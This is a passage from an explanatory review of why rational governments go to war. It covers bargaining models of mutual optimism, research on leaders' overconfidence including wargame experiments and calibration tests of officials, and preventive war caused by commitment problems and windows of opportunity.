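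Fey and Ramsay described their result in terms of a "hot line". They argued that if both governments know war is coming and can still telephone each other, one of them will always want to call with an offer that the other will accept. Slantchev and Tarar built a model with such a line, in which the satisfied government can stop the war by reopening negotiations whenever the dissatisfied one rejects an offer and chooses to fight. The satisfied government therefore never concedes anything, however strong its rival is, because it can keep what it has by talking for ever. Slantchev and Tarar call this result "obviously substantively silly". In the real world, a government can avoid war only by offering its rival at least what the rival expects to get by fighting.

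They also reject the comparison with trade. An investor with good private information wants to seem ignorant, so that others will trade with him. A government with a strong army usually wants its rival to know, because a frightened rival may concede without a war. But a weak government also wants to look strong, so a show of willingness to fight may be a bluff, and a rival cannot interpret it as easily as Alice can interpret Bob's decision to play.

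### Gambling on a low offer

Slantchev and Tarar themselves attribute war to a low offer that a strong rival refuses, as in the earlier example from their model. Their game also shows when such an offer is worth the risk. Government A makes a single offer, which B either accepts or rejects by going to war. This time B is the side that knows its own strength. Suppose that B would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak, and that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak one.

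A has two sensible offers. If it offers 0.6, B accepts whether it is strong or weak, and A keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8, but a strong B fights. A would win that war with probability 0.3, so after costs it is worth only 0.2 to A. If w is the probability that B is weak, the low offer gives A an average of

0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w.

This is more than the safe 0.4 whenever w is above one third.

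| A's belief that B is weak | A's payoff from offering 0.6 | A's payoff from offering 0.2 | A's best offer | Chance of war if A's belief is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.2 | 20% |

A may take this gamble even when it thinks that B is probably strong and that war is more likely than not. If A believes there is a 0.4 chance that B is weak, it still makes the low offer, because it gains 0.4 compared with the safe offer if B accepts and loses only 0.2 if B fights. Higher costs of war make A more careful. If war cost each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, A would gamble only if it thought B more likely to be weak than strong.

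Slantchev and Tarar describe this as war through mutual optimism, because it happens only when A is hopeful enough to make the low offer and B is strong enough to refuse it. In a paper written the same year, Fey and Ramsay objected that this uses "optimism" in two senses, since B is optimistic about winning a war and A is optimistic that B will accept its offer.

This example supports the objection. When A thinks B is weak with probability 0.4, it puts its own chance of winning at 46 percent, so war is worth 0.36 to A and 0.60 to a strong B. These add up to 0.96, less than the total of 1 to be divided. Both governments would prefer a settlement that gave B slightly more than 0.6 to war, and A knows that B would accept it. A risks war because it hopes to get more. The two payoffs add up to more than 1 only when A puts the probability that B is weak above one half. When that probability is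 between one third and one half, A's gamble can lead to war without mutual optimism in the strict sense.

Fey and Ramsay had already raised another difficulty in 2007. Once B refuses the low offer, A knows that B is strong. A would now rather concede 0.6 and keep 0.4 than fight a war worth 0.2, but the rules of the game do not let it make a second offer. Slantchev and Tarar reply that A can be sure of B's strength after a refusal only because B has just two possible strengths.

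Suppose instead that B's chance of winning might be 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and that A gives these cases probabilities of about 30, 33 and 37 percent. If war costs each side 0.1, A's best offer is 0.15, which only the weakest B accepts. If B refuses, A still thinks B is more likely to be moderately strong (0.5) than very strong (0.75), by 53 percent to 47. If A unexpectedly got to make one more final offer, it would offer 0.4, which a very strong B would also refuse.

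Enough refusals would correct A's estimate. Slantchev and Tarar accept this, but say that a dissatisfied government will not keep negotiating indefinitely when it can attack. They also acknowledge an earlier finding by Tarar and Bahar Leventoğlu that when neither side holds all the bargaining power, the same model can have outcomes in which nobody gambles. The risk-return trade-off shows that private information can lead rational governments into war, but not that it must, or that both still expect to do well when war begins.

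### War without mutual optimism

In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) drop the assumption in their earlier work that both sides must agree to fight. Either government can start a war, and both have private information. In one example, which they motivate with new weapons such as poison gas, each government has gas it can use in an attack, gas masks but no usable gas, or neither. The three cases are equally likely, and neither government knows which describes its rival. The peaceful settlement is an equal split.

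| A government's chance of winning | Rival has gas | Rival has masks | Rival has neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has gas | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| It has masks | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| It has neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |

If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, a government with either gas or masks expects about 0.52 from fighting, slightly more than the 0.5 it gets from peace. Both kinds of government are optimistic based on their own information, but a government attacks only if it has gas.

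A government with masks is optimistic because it would do well against a rival with gas. A rival with gas will attack anyway, so the government's own decision matters only if the rival has no gas. In that case the chances are even and war is worth 0.45, so the government prefers peace. When two governments with masks face each other, both are optimistic and neither attacks. When a government with gas faces one with neither gas nor masks, there is a war even though the defender expects to do badly. Mutual optimism is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for war in this example.

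Fey and Ramsay also construct a war between two pessimists. Each government has a one-in-three chance of having a hidden weakness, which gives a sound rival a 65 percent chance of beating it. All other matchups are even. A sound government therefore wins 55 percent of the time on average, and if war costs 0.1 it prefers an equal split. Peace is one stable outcome, but war is another. If each government expects a sound rival to attack, its own choice matters only when the rival has the weakness. War is then worth 0.55, more than an equal split, so a sound government attacks. Both expectations come true, and war breaks out in eight cases out of nine. The model does not determine which of the two outcomes will occur.

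Their general results concern optimism on one side. If there is any situation in which one government, on its own information, prefers war to the settlement, then every equilibrium in which governments do not choose at random carries some risk of war. Whenever an equilibrium includes wars between two optimists, it also includes wars in which at least one side is not optimistic. The 2011 paper by Fey and Ramsay compares this to an office that two students share. The light may often be on when both are in, but either could have switched it on alone.

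In these examples the settlement is fixed, so neither government can buy off an optimistic rival with a better offer. To allow better offers, the 2011 paper returns to the game in which one government makes a single offer, but gives both sides private information. Depending on the details, some mutually optimistic governments settle, or some governments fight without being mutually optimistic, or both. The paper also finds that Slantchev and Tarar's exact match between optimism and war disappears once the government making the offer has even a very small amount of private information.

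A war between two confident governments is therefore weak evidence that both had to be confident for it to happen. One government's belief that it would gain by attacking may have been enough.

### Fighting from resolve

It remains unclear how two rational governments could both stay confident after each has seen that the other is ready to fight. In *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, Alexandre Debs of Yale University argues that a government may be eager for war because it has favourable intelligence about the balance of power, or because it is resolved enough to fight even with poor odds. A rival that sees the eagerness cannot tell which reason explains it.

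Suppose, as before, that B has a 70 percent chance of winning if it is strong and a 30 percent chance if it is weak, and that A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is strong. A then puts its own chance of winning at 58 percent. If only a strong B would fight, seeing B prepare for war would cut A's estimate to 30 percent. But suppose a weak B would also fight nine times out of ten, because its resolve is usually high. B's preparations then raise A's estimate of the probability that B is strong only from 30 to 32 percent, and A still thinks it has a 57 percent chance of winning. If B is in fact strong, it correctly puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent. Both governments then expect to win, even though each knows that the other is willing to fight and neither has made a mistake.

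Neither side can tell from public boasts whether a leader expects to win or is only resolved to fight. A leader who goes to war out of resolve still has reason to predict a quick victory, because the prediction motivates the troops and protects the leader's honour. Debs applies the argument to July 1914, when he thinks Russian officials doubted they would win but were resolved to fight.

The 2007 theorem still holds despite this answer, because the adding-up proof already allows governments to have different and secret costs of war. High resolve therefore cannot produce a war that needs the consent of both sides and is costly to both, but mixed motives matter when one government can attack on its own.

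How much B cares about the prize also matters less if the two sides are still bargaining. However much a weak B cares, war gives it only a 30 percent chance of getting the prize. If A offers 30 percent of the prize, a weak B should accept, so a refusal would again reveal that B is strong. B's eagerness to fight remains ambiguous evidence of its strength only if B wants something that the offer does not contain, such as honour or a reputation for standing by its allies, or if A is unwilling to improve its terms.

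*Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) extends the argument to rivals of very unequal strength. It models two governments that are each uncertain about the other's capabilities and resolve. The strong one hopes that its enemy will not survive the first battle, and may attack to avoid having to make concessions later. The weak one hopes that its enemy lacks resolve. Both can be optimistic at once because they are optimistic about different things, even when the balance of power is as lopsided as those Blainey thought safest.

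## Overconfidence as a human bias, from students to officials

Fey and Ramsay's theorem still allows mutual optimism between governments that reason badly, and psychologists have plenty of evidence that people reason badly. Dominic Johnson applied that evidence to war in *Overconfidence and War* (2004), arguing that most mentally healthy people overrate themselves and that leaders do too.

Johnson studies the tendency to overrate one's own ability or chances. Overconfidence can also mean being too certain, whether of success or failure. A general who is 95 percent sure of losing, when the evidence supports only 70 percent, is overconfident in this second sense but is unlikely to start a war.

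### Positive illusions

Johnson's argument rests on what psychologists call positive illusions: an inflated view of one's own qualities, an exaggerated sense of control over events, and unrealistic optimism about the future. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, collect some of the evidence. In one survey, 94 percent of university professors thought they were better than the average teacher at their institution. People bet more willingly on a die when they roll it themselves. Founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 percent or more, but about a third of such businesses succeed.

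People also underestimate how long their own projects will take, but not how long other people's will. They think about their plan and forget how similar tasks went before. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that this "planning fallacy" leads governments into wars they expect to be short and easy, and cites Vladimir Putin's hope of beating Ukraine in three days.

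The illusions are not universal. Kahneman and Renshon cite a study in which Japanese participants were much less prone to unrealistic optimism than Canadians. McDermott mentions experiments in which people overestimated how well they had done on a hard task but thought others had done better. If generals think about war in the same way, they may expect too much of their army and still rate it below the enemy's.

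If nearly everyone is overconfident nearly all the time, overconfidence cannot explain why a few crises end in war and most do not. Johnson's theory therefore requires the bias to vary. His book compares two crises that led to war, in 1914 and over Vietnam, with two that did not, over Munich in 1938 and Cuba in 1962, and he finds stronger positive illusions in the first two. Blainey and Van Evera make few such comparisons. But Johnson has only four cases, and anyone judging whether a leader was overconfident already knows how the crisis ended.

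### How overconfidence could pay

Natural selection should have removed a bias that only did harm. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, built a model to show how overconfidence might survive. Two individuals can each claim a prize. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight and the stronger wins, but fighting harms both. Each makes a random error in judging its rival's strength and claims the prize only if it thinks it is the stronger. An overconfident individual also overestimates its own strength.

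Boldness can be worthwhile even against an equal rival. Suppose that a prize is worth 10 units, a fight does 4 units of damage to each side, and the rival claims the prize half the time. If the rival stays away, an individual who claims the prize gets all 10. If they fight, the individual wins half the time, so the fight is worth 1 on average. Claiming is therefore worth 5.5 on average, while walking away is worth nothing. If a fight does 20 units of damage to each side, claiming loses 2.5 on average. With these odds, claiming is worthwhile only when the prize is worth more than two thirds of the damage each side suffers in a fight.

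Johnson and Fowler simulated a population in which errors of judgement followed a bell curve. Overconfident individuals took over when the prize was worth more than about 0.7 times the cost of a fight, and underconfident ones took over when it was worth less. Individuals who assessed themselves accurately won only at the threshold itself. In a simpler version, where every error was the same size, overconfidence was the only stable outcome only when the prize was worth more than 1.5 times the cost. At lower values, individuals with an accurate view of themselves could survive if the errors were small.

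The bias also grew with the size of the errors. Johnson and Fowler therefore expect people to be most overconfident about things they understand poorly, such as foreign cultures, untested leaders and new technologies, as long as the prize is large enough compared with the losses from competing.

The model leaves out bargaining. An individual that doesn't claim the prize gets nothing, whereas in Fearon's account even a weak government can usually get something by negotiating. The result also depends on losses from fighting being fairly small. In most modern wars they are large compared with what the winner gains, and the model then favours underconfidence. Johnson and Fowler answer that people may have inherited a bias that evolved when losses were smaller. That is plausible, but the model cannot test a claim about prehistory.

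*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) extended the argument from individuals to states by simulating 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state assessed its neighbours' strength correctly but multiplied its own by a fixed "confidence factor", which was above 1 for overconfident states. In every round, it attacked the neighbour it thought it had the best chance of beating, provided it put its odds at better than even. The winner took a province. The typical survivor overrated its own strength in every version of the simulation, across different grid sizes, numbers of states and other settings, with a confidence factor that ranged from 1.05 to 3.

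Overconfident states did well partly because they fought more often. Many overreached and died, but a few won several wars in a row and became too large for the others to resist. They also tended to attack weak states that other neighbours were attacking at the same time, so the victims had to divide their forces. Their advantage was greater if states attacked only when they thought the odds were heavily in their favour, because cautious states then passed up wars they would probably have won.

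In these runs, the only loss from fighting was the province that the loser gave up. When the researchers added costs for both sides, the advantage of overconfidence shrank. The simulated states also could not negotiate or form defensive alliances, so the model does little to explain why governments fight when they could save money by settling. Johnson and colleagues think it more likely that overconfidence now only slows leaders' adjustment to the rising cost of war than that it still benefits states.

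The record of countries that start wars also fits the theory. By some counts, they have lost between a quarter and a half of the wars they started since 1500, and most of those they started since 1945. But a country can lose a war without having been overconfident about it. A government that correctly thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning will still lose four such wars in ten on average, and Japan attacked Russia in 1904 at what its army considered even odds.

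### The wargame experiment

*Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), by Johnson, McDermott and several colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment on the link between confidence and attack. About 200 volunteers from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, some of them students, each played the leader of a fictional country in dispute with another over diamonds on their border. Before the game, they predicted how they would rank against the other players. In each of six rounds, as Kahneman and Renshon describe, they divided their country's wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash reserves. They also chose whether to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. The researchers paid them for taking part and promised a bonus for winning, which players could do by several strategies.

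Players generally ranked themselves too high, and those who expected to do best tended to do worst. Players who attacked without provocation were especially likely to have overrated themselves. Only men were overconfident, however, and the link between overconfidence and attack was statistically significant only among them.

The researchers also measured testosterone in the players' saliva. Across the whole group, players with more testosterone expected to do better. But men have much more testosterone than women, and the relationship disappeared when the researchers looked at men and women separately. Some other difference between the sexes could therefore explain the result.

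Later work gives little reason to blame testosterone for overconfidence. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (2025), a large randomised trial in men, found no detectable effect of a single dose on any of eight measures, including risk aversion and willingness to compete. The trial did not measure overconfidence, however, and a single dose may not have the same effect as a lifetime of higher levels.

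In the wargame, the more overconfident players were also more aggressive, as Johnson's theory requires. But the researchers did not randomly assign players to be confident or doubtful, and people who like to attack may also expect to win. The players also knew they were in a game, and may have attacked because they thought games reward it.

*Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up, replaced the game with three invented crises: a hijacked airliner, a resurgence of the Taliban in Afghanistan, and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. Acting as president of the United States, 130 male students chose whether to give way, negotiate or use force. They were told that there was no right answer. They then rated from 0 to 10 how likely their chosen policy was to succeed. Those who gave higher ratings chose more aggressive policies, as did those with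 more conservative politics.

This experiment measured the students' confidence but could not show that it was excessive, because nobody can know how the invented crises would have turned out. The students also rated their chances after choosing a policy, so the choice may have produced their confidence.

### Crossing the Rubicon

In 2011, Johnson and the political scientist Dominic Tierney developed that possibility into the Rubicon theory of war, named after the river Julius Caesar crossed with his army in 49 BC, committing himself to a civil war. They borrowed the underlying idea from psychologists who study how people make decisions and carry them out.

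While people are weighing a decision, they compare the options with fairly open minds. Once they have decided and start carrying out their choice, they pay less attention to doubts, look for information that supports the choice, and become more optimistic about the result. In a 1989 experiment, Peter Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney asked some people to think over an unresolved personal decision and others to plan how to carry out a decision they had already made. Both groups then tried to control a light by pressing a button that had no effect. The planners were more likely to believe that they controlled the light.

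Johnson and Tierney argue that leaders go through the same change once they believe war is imminent, and that their confidence rises even if the military balance has not shifted. This would explain the late turn to overconfidence that Levy observed, and why leaders remain cautious in crises that stay well short of war.

If leaders become more confident only after they have decided to fight, their confidence looks like a result of the decision rather than a cause of the war. Johnson and Tierney reply that overconfident leaders make riskier war plans, so the bias can affect how a war goes even if it did not start it. They add that leaders can believe war is coming when it is still avoidable. These leaders may then reject a compromise or provoke the other side, and so bring about the war they expected.

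Historians could test the theory with dated documents. If it is right, estimates of the chance of victory should jump when leaders conclude that war is unavoidable, even without new information about either army.

### Biases that favour hawks

Positive illusions are one of seven biases that Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on judgement, and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon examined for their likely effect on leaders in a conflict. Psychologists had documented these biases in settings unrelated to war. Nearly all of them favoured hawks. Kahneman and Renshon concluded that if a leader listened to a hawkish adviser and a dovish one, these biases would make the hawk's arguments more persuasive than they deserved to be.

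| Bias | What people tend to do | Likely effect in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental attribution error | Explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances | A government takes a rival's hostile act as proof of a hostile nature and ignores its own part in provoking it |
| Illusion of transparency | Overestimate how easily others can see their intentions | A government alarms a rival because it assumes its peaceful aims are obvious |
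| Loss aversion | Mind a loss more than they would enjoy an equal gain | Each side feels that it is giving up more than it gets |
| Risk seeking in losses | Gamble to avoid a certain loss | The losing side fights on when it should settle |
| Pseudo-certainty | Treat a possible outcome as if it were certain | A government refuses concessions that might help its rival in some future war |
| Reactive devaluation | Think less of an offer because an opponent made it | Reasonable proposals fail |

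Evidence for the attribution error includes a well-known 1967 experiment in which people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. Even when readers knew someone had told the writer which side to take, they assumed the essay largely reflected the writer's own opinion. Similarly, in interviews, political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria attributed an adversary's hostile acts to its character and its friendly acts to circumstances, so nothing the adversary did could improve its reputation.

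Of the biases on this list, only positive illusions directly raise a government's estimate of its chances of winning. Most of the others could keep two governments from settling even if they agreed on who would win, because each might overvalue what it would have to give up or distrust the other's proposals.

Kahneman and Renshon present their list of biases as a set of hypotheses for historians to check, since nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision. They also accept that suspicion is sometimes justified. In the 1930s, more European politicians should have attributed Hitler's actions to his character rather than to the Treaty of Versailles. Optimism can also favour doves, when it leads them to expect too much from negotiation.

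### Whether officials judge any better

Most of this evidence comes from students and other members of the public. National security officials might do better, because they have experience and strong reasons to be accurate. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports tests of 1,894 officials from more than forty countries, conducted between 2015 and 2023. They were studying at military colleges in Canada, Norway and the United States or at NATO's college. About three quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other departments.

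Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, which produced 63,130 judgements. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Some were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

The officials were far too sure of themselves. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 58 percent of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Using words such as "almost certain" instead of numbers made little difference. The officials did even worse on forecasts.

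The officials also did no better than the public. When they put the chance at 95 percent, they were right 62 percent of the time. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, volunteers from the general population were right 85 percent of the time at the same level of confidence. The project used different questions, so the comparison is loose. In a closer comparison, 775 people recruited online took the same survey as one group of the officials and were about equally overconfident.

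Friedman scored each person with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than 0.250. They had some knowledge, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their excess certainty worsened their scores by more than this knowledge improved them. Friedman calculates that 96 percent would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain.

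Very brief training improved officials' scores. Before the survey, Friedman showed some randomly chosen officials how overconfident earlier groups had been. They spent an average of two minutes reading this and then scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not seen it (lower is better). Nearly all of the gain came from greater caution. Even so, the trained officials did worse on average than someone who answered 50 percent every time. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

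### False positives and mutual optimism

The officials were also more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were false 43 percent of the time, while those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time.

To check that the choice of statements had not caused this, Friedman wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and assigned them at random. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100 percent. Across all the questions they added up to 110 percent, and the total exceeded 100 for 244 of the 280. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with statements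 they are given.

He thinks the same habit may contribute to mutual optimism. If the staffs of two rival governments each ask how likely their own side is to win, both may answer too high, even without vanity or nationalism. A combined excess of 10 points would be fairly harmless by itself, since it would rule out a deal only if the two sides expected their total losses from war to be less than a tenth of the prize's value.

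The effect also depends on the question asked. A staff that asks whether the enemy could defeat it may overrate the enemy, and Friedman also links false positives to exaggerated threats. If an attacker asks whether its offensive will succeed, and the defender asks whether the attacker could break through, both may overestimate the attacker, which would bring their estimates closer together.

Excess certainty is more dangerous when the two sides already disagree, each thinking itself the likely winner. Suppose the evidence justifies each government in putting its own chances at 55 percent, but each trusts its evidence too much and estimates 70 percent. If fighting would bring each side losses worth 10 percent of the prize, each expects war to be worth 60 percent of the prize, and no settlement can give both that much. But if each had grounds for slight pessimism, excess certainty would make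 both more pessimistic and a settlement easier to reach.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

In the largest earlier study of official judgements, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts who worked on the Middle East and found that the analysts were systematically underconfident instead of overconfident. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than their stated probabilities implied. Friedman also cites two smaller American studies with mixed results. In one, 199 judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons were very overconfident at first but improved over time. In the other, 99 intelligence forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

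The Canadian analysts were making forecasts as part of their jobs, while Friedman's officials were answering a quiz. Friedman suggests that organisations may curb their members' natural overconfidence and even overcorrect for it. Subject knowledge could also be part of the explanation, since the analysts were forecasting events in a region they studied full time and the quiz covered world affairs.

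Warnings against overconfidence may do harm if the Canadian result is typical of intelligence work. According to *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018), intelligence training pays great attention to overconfidence and almost none to underconfidence. Analysts who hear only that they are too sure may hedge even judgements they have good reason to trust, which makes their reports less useful to decision-makers.

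Friedman accepts that officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision about war, so his results measure their first intuitions. He argues that these intuitions still matter, because people tend to stay close to their first impressions and leaders in a crisis are often short of time. Even without that pressure, he says, senior members of George W. Bush's administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq. They relied on an intuition that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

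The surveys measured how sure officials were about world affairs in general and were not designed to show whether officials overrate their own side. The surveys therefore support Johnson's claim that officials share ordinary human biases, but are weaker evidence for his claim that leaders expect too much from war.

### Advisers, groups and personal rule

Leaders rarely decide on war alone, and the people around them might catch their mistakes. The research Friedman reviews is divided on whether groups correct individual biases. Groups whose members have different views and information can reduce these biases, but in experiments on foreign policy, hawkish biases survived group discussion. Groups of like-minded people may also end up with more extreme views than their members started with.

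A common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the plan. McDermott observes that a leader can easily sideline such a person. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter was planning a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, opposed it. Carter held the decisive meetings when he knew Vance would be away. McDermott recommends asking people to explain why they might be wrong, and making predictions and getting prompt feedback on them, as weather forecasters do. She wants governments to write such steps into their rules before a crisis, because leaders rarely feel they have time for them once it begins.

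In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost finds that leaders miscalculate less often when their military, diplomatic and intelligence agencies all take part in decisions and can see each other's information. An agency that knows a rival will check its claims has more reason to be careful. Leaders do worse when they keep the agencies apart or shut them out. Jost bases this on data from many countries and on detailed histories of China, India, Pakistan and the United States.

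Many leaders still choose the worse arrangement, and Jost thinks they often have a reason. Agencies that share information and have regular access to decisions are also better placed to turn against the leader, so a leader who fears a coup may accept poor advice on foreign policy in return for safety at home. On this account, false optimism can come from a sensible political choice as well as from cognitive bias, and two minutes of training would not change that choice.

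McDermott expects the problem to be worst under personalist leaders, who don't share power with a party, an army or other institutions. They choose advisers more for loyalty than competence, and those advisers may fear for their jobs or their lives if they disagree. Such leaders may also be unusually confident to begin with. McDermott cites Stephen Rosen's argument that boldness helps tyrants win power, and that they then learn from their success to trust their instincts. She thinks new military technology makes this more dangerous, because few people understand it and a personalist leader is unlikely to have those who do close by or to listen to them.

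Her article draws together existing research and does not test the claim with new data. The political scientist Jessica Weeks had found in 2012 that personalist dictatorships and military regimes start more international conflicts than democracies do, while civilian regimes run by a party do not. Personal rule could produce this pattern by breeding overconfidence, but the pattern could also arise if personalist rulers judge their chances as well as anyone but suffer less when a war goes badly. Telling these explanations apart would require records of what the rulers expected before they attacked, which they have little reason to keep or release.

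## Wars started because a chance was closing

A government can judge its odds correctly, know that they are poor, and still attack. The Japanese army gave itself an even chance against Russia in 1904, and according to Fearon, its chief of staff believed those odds held only if the attack began at once. A leader in this position compares the war he could fight today with the war or bargain he expects later.

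Political scientists use "window of opportunity" to mean a temporary military advantage that tempts its holder to act before it fades. A "window of vulnerability" is a temporary or coming weakness that a government fears its rival will exploit. One decline can open both windows if it will take a country from dominance to helplessness. A preventive war is one that a government starts now because it expects the balance of strength to shift against it.

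According to Van Evera, Jack Levy's 1987 article on declining power was the first published discussion of windows as a cause of war. It traced preventive war to the belief that a rival is gaining military power and to fear of the consequences. In later work, Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motivation, which may contribute to many wars, rather than of preventive war as a separate type.

Preventive attacks differ from preemptive ones, in which a government strikes because it expects its rival to attack soon and thinks that whoever strikes first will gain. Either side may want to preempt, but only the declining side has a preventive motive, since the rising side would rather wait.

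### Promises that a stronger rival would break

The rising government wants to avoid war for now, so it should be willing to promise its rival permanently generous terms in exchange for peace. But nobody can make it keep that promise once it is stronger. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both governments would prefer such a guarantee to fighting, but both know it would be worthless. Fearon shows that this commitment problem can cause a war even between governments that have no secrets from each other and agree about everything, including who would win.

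Suppose A and B dispute a territory that yields 1 unit of income per period forever. Both value income in the next period at 0.9 of the same income today, so the stream is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. The winner of a war keeps the territory permanently, and the war costs each side 0.1 per period from then on. A's chance of winning is 0.6 today but will be 0.3 from the next period. Both governments know all this.

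If A attacks today, it can expect (0.6 − 0.1) × 10 = 5. If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most the territory's whole income today, which is 1. From the next period B would win a war with probability 0.7, so war would then be worth (0.7 − 0.1) × 10 = 6 to B. B will therefore leave A no more than 4 of the 10 units available from then on, and those 4 are worth 3.6 today. The best peace B can credibly offer is worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 to A, which is less than the 5 it expects from war, so A attacks.

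Neither side in this example is optimistic. War is worth 5 to A and 3 to B, a total of 8, while in peace they could share 10. If B could commit to giving A 60 percent of the income in every period, A would get 6 and B would get 4, so both would do better than in war. But in the next period B could get 6 by fighting and only 4 by keeping its promise.

A broken promise is not enough to cause a war by itself. As Debs points out, a government that expects its rival to demand more later can ask for more in advance. War follows only when the coming shift is too large for any advance payment to cover. Here A could take everything today and still be 0.4 short. Small changes to the numbers would restore peace:

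| Version of the example | War today is worth, to A | Best peace B can credibly offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 5.00 | 4.60 | War |
| It falls only to 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.50 | Peace |
| It falls to 0.45 next period and to 0.3 the period after | 5.00 | 5.14 | Peace |
| It falls from 0.6 to 0.3, but war costs each side 0.15 per period | 4.50 | 5.05 | Peace |
| It falls from 0.3 to nothing | 2.00 | 1.90 | War |

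In the last row, A attacks even though both A and B expect A to lose. Speed matters because the same total decline, spread over two periods as in the third row, leaves room for a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several apparently different routes to war.

A large first-strike advantage can leave two states with no peaceful settlement that both prefer to attacking. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose each state has a 65 percent chance of winning if it attacks first, and fighting loses each side the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize. Each then expects 55 percent from attacking first and won't accept less to keep the peace, but the prize can't be divided to give both that much. Fearon doubts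 that this often causes war on its own, because rivals usually live in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more often narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other bargaining problems harder to solve.

Powell also describes how spending on arms can make peace too expensive even if the balance of power never changes. If A's chance of winning stayed at 0.6, the two sides' payoffs from war would still add up to 8. Suppose each side has to spend 0.12 per period on arms to deter the other, and the winner of a war could stop spending. Peace would then be worth 10 − 2.4 = 7.6 to the two sides together, which is less than 8, so no settlement could satisfy both.

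### Wars between governments that understood each other

Powell thinks hidden information is a poor explanation for some wars. In the usual models, a government that knew exactly what its rival would accept would always concede it, however much it was. Britain made concessions in the 1930s, when it did not know how much Hitler wanted. By late August 1939 it knew much more and was less willing to concede. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

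An obvious reply is that Hitler doubted Britain would fight for Poland after it had given way over Czechoslovakia. Powell accepts that 1939 can be read this way, but thinks such doubts do much less to explain Germany's all-out air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940.

False optimism also has difficulty explaining long civil wars. If fighting reveals who is stronger, the two sides should soon settle. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell cites Fearon's finding that after a few years both sides usually have an accurate idea of each other's strength and resolve. In this view, they keep fighting because neither can trust the other to honour a peace.

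### How windows raise the risk of war

Rising states want to avoid a war as much as declining ones want to start it, so the two pressures might be expected to cancel out. Van Evera argues that they don't, because windows also damage the diplomacy that could keep the peace. He lists seven effects:

| Effect of a window | Why it makes war more likely | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive attack | The declining state fights before it gets weaker | Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, after Egypt had bought a large quantity of Czech arms |
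| Riskier diplomacy | An unwanted war looks less bad if a later one would be worse | In 1953 an American presidential study group proposed an aggressive strategy that it admitted might lead to general war |
| Worthless promises | The declining state expects its rival to break any agreement | Arab leaders in 1930s Palestine feared that Zionists would break an accord once Jewish numbers had grown |
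| Expectation of war | Governments strike because they think others soon will | Hitler told his generals in 1939 that Poland would attack if Germany ever moved against France |
| Hidden grievances | The rising state conceals its aims until it is strong, so nobody can address or deter them | Hitler spoke of securing world peace in 1933, while Germany was weak |
| Haste | Negotiators run out of time | The Soviet Union attacked Finland in 1939 before the Finns realised that refusal meant war |
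| New demands | A state that has grown stronger wants privileges to match, and its rivals refuse | Germans demanded a wider empire before the First World War |

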